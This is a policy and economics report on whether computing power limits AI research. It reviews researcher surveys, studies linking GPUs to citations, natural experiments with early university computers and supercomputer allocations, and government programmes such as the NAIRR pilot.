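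Seventy-six percent of those who answered one question thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current approaches" would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Respondents chose which topics to answer, so the number who answered this question may be well below 475. Only 55 percent of respondents answered questions on one other topic, and 31 percent on another.

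News reports made the result sound like a judgement on the value of compute. Fortune (2025) published it in an article that also mentioned the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and energy. TechSpot, a technology news site, wrote that 76 percent doubted that "adding more computing power and data" to current models would lead to AGI.

The question was about where current methods will lead, while the bottleneck debate is about what would help research now. A respondent who thinks language models will never reach AGI may still want thousands of GPUs to test a different design, and one who expects scaling to succeed may work on mathematical theory and need only a laptop. Doubt about reaching AGI also doesn't imply that extra compute has stopped improving models, which could get much better without becoming generally intelligent.

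The AAAI report's chapter on ethics and safety came closer to covering what researchers need. Nearly 58 percent of the chapter's respondents were concerned about a lack of resources for AI ethics research, but "resources" could mean money, staff or GPUs. The chapter's chairs, Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, also asked whether academics need much larger compute budgets, but left the question open.

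### Scientists, safety researchers and universities

Scientists outside computer science increasingly use AI. *Strategic White Paper on AI Infrastructure for Particle, Nuclear, and Astroparticle Physics* (2025) includes a survey, run from July to November 2024, of 137 people, 84 percent of them affiliated with European institutions. It asked 40 questions, including some about AI tools, available computing and future needs. The organisers recruited through physics mailing lists and then made extra appeals to groups that work on high-performance computing. That makes sense for planning a shared computing centre, but it probably brought in many people who already use large machines.

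*The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025), a community paper by researchers in those fields, made more specific requests, for shared, moderate-scale GPU clusters and for grants that include computing time. It described cloud computing as too expensive for general use but attractive for large, short jobs, which matches the gap that Khandelwal and colleagues found in university budgets.

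GPU time may not be the main obstacle for researchers who study the reliability and security of AI. IAPS's *Expert Survey* of research priorities in this area concludes that limited access to models impedes research, and recommends that governments help expand access. Renting more GPUs doesn't let a researcher examine the inner workings of a model that its developer keeps private. The survey also calls for more training, because specialists are scarce.

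Faculty members and industry researchers described a similar mixture of barriers at a workshop on cooperation between universities and companies. *Breadth of Practices in Academia-Industry Relationships* (Hall, Jain and Sarkar, 2025) lists limited access to cloud computing and GPUs, mismatched incentives and timelines, and administrative friction. Its summary doesn't rank them.

Needs assessments like this are useful for learning what kind of help people want. They are weaker evidence of how much that help matters, because a group writing to funders has little reason to leave out any need.

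Records of who uses public computers have a different weakness, which is that they don't show why some researchers use them less. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that US universities with the highest level of research activity accounted for about 71 percent of the users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023, and roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Researchers elsewhere may need less compute, or they may not know how to apply for it and use it.

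### The surveys side by side

| Survey | Who answered | When | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting Transformative AI* | AI experts | Published 2019 | How would unlimited compute affect the pace of AI research? | 51% expected it to at least double |
| Lee and colleagues | 312 language-technology researchers | July 2021 | How many GPUs do you have? Has a shortage stopped important experiments? | 62% had fewer than eight; 57% had been unable to run experiments |
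| CSET | 533 AI researchers in the US, including 123 partial responses | Summer 2022 | What would you buy first if your project's budget doubled? | 52% chose people, about 20% compute |
| AI Impacts | 738 authors from two conferences | June–August 2022 | How much less progress would there have been with less of each input? | Median loss of 60% for hardware, 25% for researcher effort |
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 authors from six conferences and journals | October 2023 | The same | Hardware first; researcher effort and algorithms last |
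| Khandelwal and colleagues | 50 academics | April 2024 | Which GPUs can you use, and for how long? What is your cloud budget? | About four GPUs for days; 85% had no cloud budget |
| AAAI | 475 people, mostly academics | Published March 2025 | Will scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely |

### Why the answers differ

Some of these surveys measured how much compute people had, which is a poor guide to how much a lack of it limited them. In Lee and colleagues' survey, researchers at small companies reported having some of the fewest GPUs but the least trouble running experiments. CSET likewise found that the heaviest users of compute worried most. Four GPUs may be plenty for someone who adapts existing models to medical records, but far too few for someone who wants to test a new way of training models. Of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents,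 70 to 80 percent used GPUs for tasks such as running models, adapting them or training small ones, and only 17 percent had trained models of up to a billion parameters from scratch. That low figure could reflect a lack of interest or a lack of GPUs, though most respondents weren't fully satisfied with their access.

Researchers also report a shortage of compute more often when asked about compute alone than when asked to choose between it and other resources. Suppose 100 researchers each lost an experiment last year because they had too few GPUs, and 80 of them lost three more because they had nobody to write the code. All 100 would honestly report a shortage of compute, yet 80 might spend new money on a programmer without contradicting themselves. The surveys by Lee and colleagues and by Khandelwal and colleagues would have recorded the lost experiments and the dissatisfaction with compute,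 while CSET's budget question would have recorded the preference for a programmer.

Small changes in wording can greatly change even experts' answers. AI Impacts found in its earlier surveys that answers depended on how it framed a question, so it now often asks about the same thing in several ways. In 2023, it asked some people how likely AI was to outperform humans at every task by certain years, and asked others in what year the chance of this would reach certain levels. The first group's answers put a 50 percent chance 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away. CSET's questions about compute and talent differed in wording far more than these two did.

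The way some surveys recruited people probably raised the shortage they reported. People who are unhappy with their computing resources are the most likely to be interested in a Twitter link to a survey on the subject, and their friends may share the problem. Lee and colleagues warn that theirs is "by no means a representative study". An open link's response rate can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many people saw it. AI Impacts used a list of authors and got a much higher response rate than CSET. In the journal version of the 2023 results, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared groups of researchers and found that most had responded at similar rates. That makes a skewed sample less likely, but it can't rule out differences in things they didn't measure, such as access to GPUs.

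Recruitment can't explain everything, though. More than a third of Lee and colleagues' respondents said they had not been prevented from running important experiments, so the survey didn't attract only people with a grievance.

The two surveys also covered different subfields. Everyone in the ACL survey worked on language, where large pretrained models were already standard, while CSET's respondents came from many fields. We would therefore expect their answers to differ even if both samples were perfect.

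The ACL and CSET surveys both came before ChatGPT, so its arrival can't explain any difference between them, though it may help explain why academics were dissatisfied in 2024. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) reports another survey, from late 2024, which asked authors about GPUs, data and human labour, but nobody seems to have repeated CSET's budget question.

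The answer could well be different now. Coding agents do some of the work that researchers in 2022 would have hired an engineer to do, and GPU rental prices have risen, so compute may be a more common first choice. More efficient algorithms would reduce the need for compute among researchers whose projects have stayed the same size.

### What a better survey would ask

A decisive survey would ask researchers to choose between a stated amount of GPU time and a stated sum of money, such as 10,000 H100 GPU-hours or $35,000 to spend on anything except compute. That much GPU time would run an eight-GPU server for about 52 days and would cost $35,300 at the median advertised price in October 2026.

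If respondents could spend the money on GPUs, most would take it whenever it was enough to buy the offered hours, and their answers would show little about research. Because they can't, someone who prefers the GPU time expects it to help more than the same value in salaries, data or equipment, and so meets the definition of being limited by compute.

To measure how strong the preference is, the organisers could vary the sum at random, offering each person $10,000, $20,000, $35,000 or $70,000 as the alternative to GPU time. If half of a group still chose GPU time over $70,000, compute would be worth about twice its price to the typical member. If half took the money at $10,000, most of the group would gain more from other spending.

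The amount of GPU time offered should vary too, because some projects are impossible without a lot of compute. A researcher who wants to train a large model may turn down 10,000 hours as useless but gladly give up $350,000 for 100,000 hours. The offer should also state whether the GPUs have fast links and how long the wait would be. Some respondents could receive a second offer in which the money may be spent on compute. Anyone who then chose 10,000 GPU-hours over $50,000, which could buy about 14,000 at the advertised price, would evidently have trouble getting GPUs even with the money to pay for them.

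People who have adapted to a shortage need to be asked a different question. The organisers could ask what respondents would work on over the next three years if GPUs were free, and whether they had ever changed subject because of compute. They could then ask respondents to make the same choice again for the project they would most like to do. To reach people who left the field, the organisers could take papers published five or ten years ago and look up their authors' current addresses.

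The invitation should say the survey is about research in general and not mention compute. The organisers should draw names at random, pay people to answer, and try harder to reach some of those who ignore the first emails, to see whether their answers differ. They should report separate results for frontier developers, academics who work on large models, and everyone else. About 400 responses from each group would give a margin of error of around five percentage points. Getting that many would be hardest at frontier developers, whose staff may need permission to answer. The survey could ask those researchers to choose between a larger share of their company's GPUs and another colleague, since they rarely control a budget.

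People don't receive what they choose in a hypothetical survey, so they may answer carelessly or exaggerate a need to try to influence funders. A government agency could avoid this by making some of the offers real. For example, it could survey 1,200 researchers, pick one in 50 at random and give them what they had chosen. The 24 awards, worth about $35,000 each, would cost roughly $850,000. Repeating the same questions every year or two would show whether the answers change as chips, algorithms and coding agents do.

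## What publication records show

Publication records show most clearly that universities now build hardly any of the most notable AI models. They give less clear evidence on whether a shortage of compute holds back universities' other work.

### Who builds the largest models

Besiroglu and colleagues studied 650 notable machine-learning models. A model counted as notable if it advanced the state of the art, had historical importance, or came from a paper among the most-cited 10 percent of its time. They called a model large if it used more compute than three-quarters of the models of its time. In the early 2010s, academic laboratories built about 65 percent of the large models. By the early 2020s their share had fallen to about 10 percent, and in 2022 industry-only teams trained about 81 percent.

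Universities were furthest behind in models that learn from raw data without human labels, such as language models. The largest one from an academic-led team was ProtT5-XXL, a model of protein sequences. Even with supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, its developers used less than 1 percent of the compute used for industry's largest model. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one.

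Companies now release almost all notable models. Stanford HAI counts 95 released in 2025, of which 87 came from companies, five from companies and universities working together, two from other organisations, and one from a university alone. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42 of the 95.

These figures don't continue Besiroglu and colleagues' series, because they cover all notable models instead of only the large ones. They also depend on which models Epoch AI's staff choose by hand. A model from 2025 has had little time to collect citations or become historically important, so the staff probably choose recent models more for state-of-the-art results, which favour developers with a lot of compute. But a ratio of 87 to 1 is too large for the selection method to explain.

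A shortage of compute is only one possible reason. Besiroglu and colleagues also point out that large clusters need specialised engineers, whom academic groups seldom have, and that companies may be more interested than professors in small improvements to well-studied methods. The second of these reasons would reflect researchers' preferences rather than a lack of resources.

China offers some evidence that compute and money matter. Chinese research organisations produced a notable share of the large models built outside industry, which Besiroglu and colleagues attribute to the government's unusually generous support for laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. But that support included funding as well as compute, so it may also have paid for engineers.

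### What academics work on instead

Universities are still doing AI research. According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI publications worldwide rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, and academics wrote most of them. *Structural Shifts in Institutional Participation and Collaboration* (2026) also found an unprecedented surge in AI preprints after ChatGPT's release.

Academics even write most of the papers about foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. For *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues counted these papers at eight leading conferences and assigned each to its senior author's employer. The table combines their count with Stanford HAI's figures.

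| | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 1% | 92% |
| Foundation-model papers, 2022–2024 | 74% | 22% |
| All AI publications, 2024 | 68% | 11% |

Academics can write so many papers about foundation models because most of this research uses models that others have trained. Only 13 percent of the papers that Hao and colleagues collected were mainly about pretraining. About 36 percent dealt with adapting a trained model and 49 percent with running one. Researchers most often used Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download.

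This shift began before ChatGPT. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of NeurIPS papers on BERT and its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, when they made up about 3 percent of the conference's papers. Academics can download a model and study the result of a training run that no university could have paid for, but only if a company chooses to release the model.

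Besiroglu and colleagues also looked for signs that academics leave subjects that come to need more compute. They counted terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers from the 25 largest areas of machine learning. Between 2012 and 2021, a 10 percent rise in an area's use of these terms was associated with a 1.7 percent fall in the share of papers by purely academic teams. In language modelling, the fall was 2.8 percent. Counting words is a crude way to measure compute, and a subject that becomes profitable will attract both companies and more compute. Still, the result is consistent with academics moving away from compute-heavy work while publishing more overall.

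Companies may be publishing less of their best work. Stanford HAI counted 19 company papers among the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six among those of 2024, even though companies were building nearly all the notable models. In 2025, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code. Papers therefore provide little evidence about whether compute limits frontier developers, whose most expensive experiments may never be published.

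### Do papers with more GPUs get more citations?

If compute limits ordinary research, one might expect groups with more of it to produce more influential papers. Two recent studies tested this by comparing the GPU details reported in papers with those papers' citations.

Hao and colleagues examined 5,889 accepted papers about foundation models. The median paper used four GPUs, the same number that academics in the 2024 Brown University survey said they could typically use. The mean was 46, because a few papers used far more. The number of GPUs correlated only modestly with citations. Their total speed correlated more strongly, so the kind of chip seems to matter as well as the quantity.

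They also compared accepted papers with 613 that were rejected by or withdrawn from ICLR, another large AI conference. ICLR was the only one of the eight conferences that made its rejected papers public. The accepted papers used more GPUs on average, but the two distributions were very similar. The study concludes that greater GPU power translates into a higher chance of publishing at top conferences, which is a stronger claim than this comparison supports.

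Only 16.5 percent of the papers stated how many GPUs the authors had used, so the median of four rests on roughly a thousand papers. To check the figures, Hao and colleagues surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers. For 140 of these papers, they had both a published number and the author's answer. The author had used more GPUs than the paper stated in 46 percent of these cases, the same number in 39 percent, and fewer in 15 percent. Some authors had left experiments out of the paper, and others had used several clusters but described only the one that ran most of the experiments.

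Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined one field in more detail in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, using 13,921 papers from three leading language technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. For each paper that gave enough detail, they multiplied the number of GPUs by the top speed of one GPU to get its "GPU capability". Eight A100s at 312 teraFLOPS each, for example, have a capability of 2,496 teraFLOPS. Median capability rose from 91 teraFLOPS in 2020 to 1,248 in 2025, the speed of four A100s. Most of the growth came from newer chips and from groups using three to eight GPUs instead of one or two. Even in 2025, only 12 percent of the papers that reported a GPU count used nine or more.

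GPU capability was far more concentrated than citations. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20 percent of papers with the most capability had 84 to 90 percent of the total, but received only 27 to 32 percent of the citations. If those shares are 87 and 30 percent, the average paper in this group has about 27 times as much capability as the average paper outside it, but only 1.7 times as many citations.

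That comparison mixes papers on different subjects. Work on language-model agents uses many more GPUs than work on grammar, and may attract more citations because the subject is fashionable. Chen and colleagues therefore ranked each paper by citations against others on the same topic from the same year, and adjusted for the conference, the size of the team and the number of organisations. They used 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023, because newer papers had not had enough time to collect citations.

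A tenfold increase in computing capability was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in this ranking, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.3 to 5.8 points. For example, if a paper written with four A100s has more citations than 50 percent of the papers like it, a similar paper written with 40 A100s would be expected to have more citations than 53 to 54 percent of them.

Knowing a paper's hardware also helped very little in predicting its rank. R² is the share of the differences in rank between papers that a model accounts for, from 0 for none to 1 for all. Adding GPU capability to what Chen and colleagues already knew about each paper raised R² by 0.0042, so hardware accounted for less than half of 1 percent of the differences. Citations depend on so many things, including luck, that a useful input can have a low R². The 3.5 points are better evidence of how much GPUs matter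 to a typical paper.

Other ways of measuring success gave rather different answers.

| Outcome | Change with ten times the GPU capability |
|---|---|
| Citation rank within topic and year | +3.5 points |
| Citation rank in a broader comparison | +1.3 points, not statistically significant |
| Expected number of citations | +61% |
| Chance of being in the most-cited 10% | +3.8 percentage points |
| Chance of winning an award | +0.9 percentage points, not statistically significant |

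Citations can rise by 61 percent while rank rises by only 3.5 points, because a few papers receive a huge number of citations. Suppose two sets of 100 papers have identical citation counts, except that one paper in the set produced with more GPUs becomes a standard reference and gets 2,000. That set's average is then much higher, but its typical rank is almost the same. Extra GPUs may therefore matter little for most papers and a lot for a few, which an analysis of ranks would largely miss. The 61 percent figure is more relevant to the field's biggest advances, although an estimate that depends heavily on a few papers is less reliable.

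The number of GPUs was a more consistent predictor than how new they were. When Chen and colleagues separated the two, having ten times as many GPUs was associated with 1.7 times the odds of winning an award, while newer hardware made no clear difference. More GPUs may allow more thorough experiments, or they may be a sign of a well-organised laboratory.

### Why a weak link doesn't settle the matter

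GPU capability measures the hardware, not how much it was used. A group that runs a finished model on eight A100s for an afternoon uses about 40 GPU-hours, while a group that trains on eight A100s for three months uses about 17,500. Both would have the same capability in Chen and colleagues' data. The team checked 240 papers that named their GPUs, and only 92 also gave some indication of how much the authors had used them.

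Errors of this kind usually make a relationship look weaker than it is, because papers that used little compute end up in the same group as papers that used a lot. Another problem is that some researchers rent access to a company's model. Their papers may depend on a lot of computation in the company's data centre, but they often have no GPUs to report. Chen and colleagues left such papers out instead of counting them as using no compute, so their results don't cover this popular way of doing research.

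Differences between research groups can make the link look stronger than it is. A famous laboratory has more GPUs, but it also attracts better students, has more experienced authors and gets more attention for whatever it publishes. For 2,077 papers, Chen and colleagues had information on the authors' earlier citations and their institutions' standing. When they controlled for these, the gain from ten times the capability fell only from 3.1 points to 2.7. They could not control for how good a group's ideas were or how well its members worked together, because no database records either.

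The same difficulty affects research outside computer science. *AI and Supercomputing are Powering the Next Wave of Breakthrough Science* (2025) covers more than five million papers and finds that work combining AI with supercomputing is more often novel and among the most cited. But scientists often have to convince a committee that their project deserves time on a supercomputer, so promising projects would be more likely to use one even if the machine added nothing to their success.

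Comparing papers on the same topic creates a different problem, because it excludes one way compute might help. If 64 GPUs let a group move from a neglected topic to a popular one, its citations may rise considerably. Chen and colleagues would compare the new paper only with others on the popular topic, so their result would not include the benefit of moving.

The most serious gap in publication records is the research that nobody did. Suppose ten groups each have an idea that needs 64 GPUs, but only two have that many. Those two publish their results. The other eight switch to projects that need four GPUs, and their papers are cited about as often. The records would show no link between GPUs and citations, even though a shortage of compute had prevented eight of the ten original projects. Researchers who are good at fitting their projects to their machines would produce this pattern.

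Citations are also an imperfect measure of progress. They show that other researchers found a paper useful, or at least needed to mention it. A method that works only on thousands of GPUs may get few citations because few people can try it, while a widely used test for language models may get thousands without making any model better. An important improvement that a company keeps secret gets none.

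To show whether compute is the binding constraint, a study would have to compare what GPUs add to citations with what another researcher or a better dataset would add for the same price. Neither study makes that comparison. Going from four A100s to 40 for one month would cost about $53,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Even if the estimated gain of 3.5 points were exactly right, we could not judge whether it was a good return without knowing what else the money could have achieved.

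### Natural experiments

Giving GPUs to researchers at random would be the best way to isolate the effect of compute, but nobody appears to have published such an experiment with AI researchers. The next best option is a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes researchers' access to compute for reasons unrelated to their ability. These are rare too. *Powering Innovation* (2026), which compares universities with and without supercomputing facilities, describes "an absence of empirical research" on the effects of such machines.

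#### The rise of GPUs after 2012

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, used AlexNet's victory in the 2012 ImageNet contest as the event whose effects they measured. Before then, most AI researchers worked on ordinary processors, so a small department could compete with a large one on roughly equal terms. AlexNet showed that neural networks trained on GPUs could clearly beat other methods at recognising images. Few people had expected this, so universities and companies could not have prepared for it.

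Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences, some on AI and some on subjects such as software engineering that deep learning had barely affected. They combined the non-AI conferences into a comparison group that had followed the same trend as the AI conferences before 2012. They used the difference between the two after 2012 to estimate the effect of deep learning's rise.

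| Group | Change in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 in the world | +40 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5 |

The negative figures mean that lower-ranked universities published fewer papers at these conferences than they would have without deep learning. They may still have published more than before, or published elsewhere. A conference accepts a limited number of papers, so a surge of good work from companies can push out other researchers even if their work has not got worse.

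The estimates are good evidence that deep learning helped companies and elite universities at the expense of others, but much weaker evidence that compute was the reason. Deep learning also made large private datasets and experienced specialists more valuable. Large companies hired 180 professors away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, according to a count cited by Ahmed and Wahed. Companies also had a new commercial reason to do AI research, and a comparison with software engineering conferences can't control for that.

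To connect the change to compute, Ahmed and Wahed analysed the words in the papers and found that large technology companies published more on deep learning than either group of universities. This shows that the companies favoured deep learning, but not whether compute or another advantage led them to it. Compute alone also does not easily explain the success of elite universities, because Ahmed and Wahed write that these universities lacked compute and large datasets too. They suggest that elite universities made up for this by working with companies, which wanted the scientists they trained. If so, talent gave elite universities access to compute, while lower-ranked universities were short of both.

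#### The first university computers

The arrival of digital computers at universities allows a cleaner test. Between 1951 and 1969, 184 US research universities installed their first one. In a 2026 draft, *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, Aldighieri and Malpassi traced 2,200 installations through old surveys and archives and linked them to publication records.

A simple comparison would also have been misleading here, because many of the scientists who used computers would probably have been successful without them. They received 4.3 times as many citations as scientists who didn't use computers, even after allowing for how many papers they wrote, where they worked and what they studied.

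Aldighieri and Malpassi therefore relied on the date each university got its computer. An early computer could cost $1.5 million, about $15 million in today's money, so the date often depended on a donation or a special grant. New York University got a UNIVAC I in November 1952 through a joint venture with the Atomic Energy Commission. The manufacturer donated the same model to the University of Chicago in May 1958. Scientists at other universities could rarely use these computers remotely.

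They also divided subjects by how much calculation researchers had done by hand or with mechanical devices in the early 1940s, because computers should have helped subjects with a lot of calculation more than the others. To see how the two comparisons work together, suppose University A installs a computer in 1955 and University B has none until 1962. The table gives made-up numbers of papers for each.

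| | 1954 | 1960 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| University A, calculation-heavy subjects | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| University A, other subjects | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| University B, calculation-heavy subjects | 100 | 125 | 25 |
| University B, other subjects | 100 | 115 | 15 |

Calculation-heavy subjects grew by 30 papers more than other subjects at A, and by 10 more at B. The difference, 20 papers, is the estimated effect of the computer. Comparing subjects within a university removes the effect of anything that helped the whole university, such as a rich donor. Comparing A with B removes the effect of anything that helped calculation-heavy subjects across the country, such as military interest in physics.

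Ten years after a university got a computer, its calculation-heavy areas of the physical sciences were publishing about 15 percent more than other areas, relative to universities that didn't have one yet. Their papers also received about 22 percent more citations each. In the social sciences, the gains were about 10 percent in papers and 32 percent in citations per paper. Before computers arrived, citation rates were nearly the same in calculation-heavy areas and other areas.

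The results for the life and health sciences were too noisy to support a conclusion. In those subjects, the amount of hand calculation in the 1940s poorly predicted who would later use computers. The method also assumes that, without computers, the gap between subjects would have changed in the same way at every university. A university that bought a computer and won large physics grants at the same time would violate this assumption, though money for installing computers often came from separate sources.

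The rise in both the number of publications and their citations suggests that a lack of computing power had been holding some research back. Aldighieri and Malpassi give the example of weather forecasting. In 1922, Lewis Fry Richardson described how to calculate a weather forecast, but nobody could do the arithmetic fast enough for it to be useful until a team used a digital computer in 1950. After computers were installed, researchers also moved towards simulation and new mathematical methods.

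Neural networks have a similar history, since the basic idea was decades old when GPUs made it practical. But a university's first computer gave it something new and was about 1,000 times faster than earlier machines, whereas most AI researchers today already have some GPUs. Going from four to eight may help far less. Extra compute should help most where researchers have a well-developed idea and already know what they would calculate.

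#### Supercomputer time cut by a formula

Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, studied a change of this smaller kind. Until 2022, a US government programme called XSEDE gave scientists time on supercomputers around the country. A committee estimated how much time each project needed, without knowing how much was available. Because demand always exceeded supply, administrators used a formula to cut the amounts. Two projects with the same needs could get different shares of what they needed, depending on how busy the machines were that quarter.

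The 711 projects in the study received an average of 90 percent of the computing time they needed, but a tenth of them got 59 percent or less. Boudou and McKeon compared projects in the same field that started in the same year, allowing for the amount the committee had recommended and for the share of funding from the US National Science Foundation, whose projects had priority in the formula. Getting another 10 percentage points of the time a project needed led to about 15 percent more papers, or roughly one more for the average project, which produced 6.4.

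That is a large effect, because going from 90 to 100 percent is an 11 percent increase in computing time, so the number of papers grew at least as fast as the compute. Part of the effect may come from Boudou and McKeon counting only papers that credited XSEDE or that scientists had reported to the programme. A group that ran short of computing time and finished a study on another computer might not have credited XSEDE or reported the paper. But they also left out projects with no matching papers, so the estimate misses any project that failed completely for lack of computing time.

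The extra papers did not have more citations on average, and the least-cited paper from each project had fewer. But the extra papers appeared in equally good journals and covered less popular topics. Boudou and McKeon think the topics may explain the low citations, since fewer people work on them. Judging the programme by citations per paper could therefore suggest that extra time had achieved nothing, even though scientists were publishing more and exploring less familiar questions.

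These scientists had already shown a committee that they needed a supercomputer, so they resemble the heavy users in CSET's survey more than the typical AI researcher. Their most common fields were materials research and biophysics. A simulation of a material may be useless if it is too small, and the scientist may have no other machine that can run a large enough one. An AI researcher can more often test an idea on a smaller model or download one that a company has already trained, so the same cut in computing time might reduce the number of papers by less.

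## What the evidence means for government research support

Governments that support AI research have to plan for a more varied group than the supercomputer users in Boudou and McKeon's study, including many people who would gain more from a programmer or a dataset than from GPUs. The main US programme meant for this whole group is NAIRR.

### The plan for NAIRR

In 2020, Congress told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at US universities, to set up a task force on a shared National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Its 12 members came in equal numbers from universities, government and private organisations. In its plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the task force argued that too few people outside rich companies and universities could get the compute and data that advanced AI research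 needs. It proposed a single website where US academics, non-profit groups and small businesses could get compute, data, software, training and technical help.

The task force put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of that, $2.25 billion would pay for the resources, in three rounds of $750 million two years apart to keep the equipment up to date. Running the organisation would cost $55 million to $65 million a year, and an outside evaluation another $5 million a year.

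Gelles and colleagues described the plan as a $2.25 billion bet that access to compute matters most. That is a little unfair, since the money would also pay for data, software and training. But Musser pointed out in The Hill that the task force reserved the largest sums "for large computing investments".

The plan would not give universities as much computing power as the frontier developers have. Anthropic would have spent the entire six-year budget in less than a month at the rate it was spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

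### What the pilot has provided

NSF started a smaller pilot in January 2024, using mostly existing machines and donations from companies and nonprofits. DOE's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) announced the first 35 projects that May. By mid-2026, the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators.

Researchers can apply to the NAIRR Pilot at any time with a proposal of less than three pages. *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot* (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026) reports that at least two reviewers read each proposal, and a committee then matches the successful projects to machines. The committee may give a project less than it asked for. Applicants hear back within three months, and those who succeed wait another one to three weeks to start.

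In 2024, CSET estimated that the machines in the pilot had a combined top speed of 3.77 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is a thousand petaFLOPS), which it equated with about 5,000 H100s. At 989 teraFLOPS per H100, the equivalent would be about 3,800. The Summit supercomputer supplied 87.5 percent of this capacity, and its operators planned to shut it down in October 2024.

AI projects also had to share these machines with other sciences, so they received only a small part of the total. CSET counted about 3.3 million hours allocated by the pilot, some on a single GPU and others on a whole server. Excluding 750,000 hours that the pilot had not tied to a particular machine, CSET estimated that the allocation came to 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP if the machines ran at top speed. An H100 would need about 900,000 hours to do that much computation, which would cost $1.8 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The allocation was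 about a sixth of the computation used to train GPT-4, and the pilot divided it among many projects.

The supply has grown since then. NSF paid for 272 more GPUs for the Delta and DeltaAI machines, which now give NAIRR projects 2.6 million A100-equivalent GPU-hours a year, according to ACCESS's *Investing in the Future of Research*. At 16-bit speeds, that equals about 820,000 H100-hours. NSF also announced a gift of a million H100-hours from the cloud company Voltage Park. Each addition is about as large as the total in CSET's 2024 estimate.

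Researchers had asked for far more, nearly 100 million GPU-hours in roughly the first year, according to *One Year In*, an account by OpenMined, a non-profit partner in the pilot. Dividing this by CSET's 3.3 million would be misleading because the figures come from different dates and CSET's mixes GPUs with whole servers.

Antypas, who directs the NSF office in charge of the pilot, reported in *Overview of NSF’s Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (2025) that the pilot had received more than 600 requests by April 2025 and had 350 approved projects under way. At most 58 percent of requests had therefore led to a current project, but some of the rest may still have been waiting for a decision. Antypas also reported that researchers were using 80 percent of the resources that partners had offered. Some donated resources were idle while other applicants went without, perhaps because the resources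 didn't suit their projects.

In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to set up a permanent NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The new center's tasks include building a single national website, coordinating the organisations that supply resources, and training and helping users (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). The award can't be spent on GPUs or research projects, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. It averages $7 million a year, a little more than a tenth of what the task force wanted for running the organisation.

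Nobody appears to have published a formal evaluation of the pilot's results. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* counts teams and students and describes successful projects. A group at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, for example, showed that attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting malicious code. NSF writes that much of this research would otherwise have been "difficult or impossible to conduct". That may be true, but a list of successes can't rule out the possibility that some of the teams would have found GPUs elsewhere.

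The pilot can't meet every request for GPU time, so it could test this cheaply. Reviewers could identify proposals they consider about equally good and draw lots for the remaining GPU time. Comparing the winners' work with the losers' two or three years later would show what the compute had added.

### Programmes in Canada and Utah

Canada allocates time on its national research computers through a yearly competition. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) received applications from 702 projects in 2025, 32 more than the year before. On average, it gave them 84 percent of the ordinary computing time they requested and 85 percent of the storage, but only 31 percent of the GPU time. The GPU figure accounts for differences in chip speed, because the Alliance measures GPU time in units that give faster chips more weight.

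The state of Utah, the University of Utah, a family foundation and two technology companies are spending $50 million over five years on a supercomputer with 264 NVIDIA H200 GPUs for researchers, educators and "innovators" in the state. Each GPU has a 400-gigabit link, which lets several servers train one model efficiently. Atkins and colleagues expected the machine to be fully running by autumn 2026.

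This is a large machine by academic standards. It could give 66 groups four GPUs each, the number a typical academic could use in 2024. But a frontier developer with the equivalent of a million H100s has thousands of times as much compute.

### What a long queue for free GPUs shows

OpenMined called the 100 million GPU-hours requested from the NAIRR pilot evidence of a "massive unmet need". Later in the same article, it wrote that the requests "suggest the compute is available" and that the real difficulty was getting data. The number can't support either conclusion, because it measures how much GPU time people wanted for free, not how much the pilot could supply.

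Suppose a government offers 20,000 GPU-hours, and ten groups each ask for 10,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, each request would cost $20,000 to fill. Two of the groups would choose the GPUs over $20,000 to spend on something else. The other eight would rather pay a programmer, but the government is offering only GPUs, so they ask for those. Requests are five times the supply, as they would be if compute were the bottleneck for all ten.

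Applicants may also ask for more than they need. Someone who expects to get 31 percent of a request has a reason to triple it. XSEDE dealt with this problem by having a committee estimate what each project needed before administrators made any cuts.

Some errors go the other way. Researchers who expect a refusal, or have never heard of the programme, don't apply. Someone who needs GPUs for a conference deadline in six weeks can't wait three months for a decision, and NSF concluded in its review of the pilot's first year that access might have to become faster.

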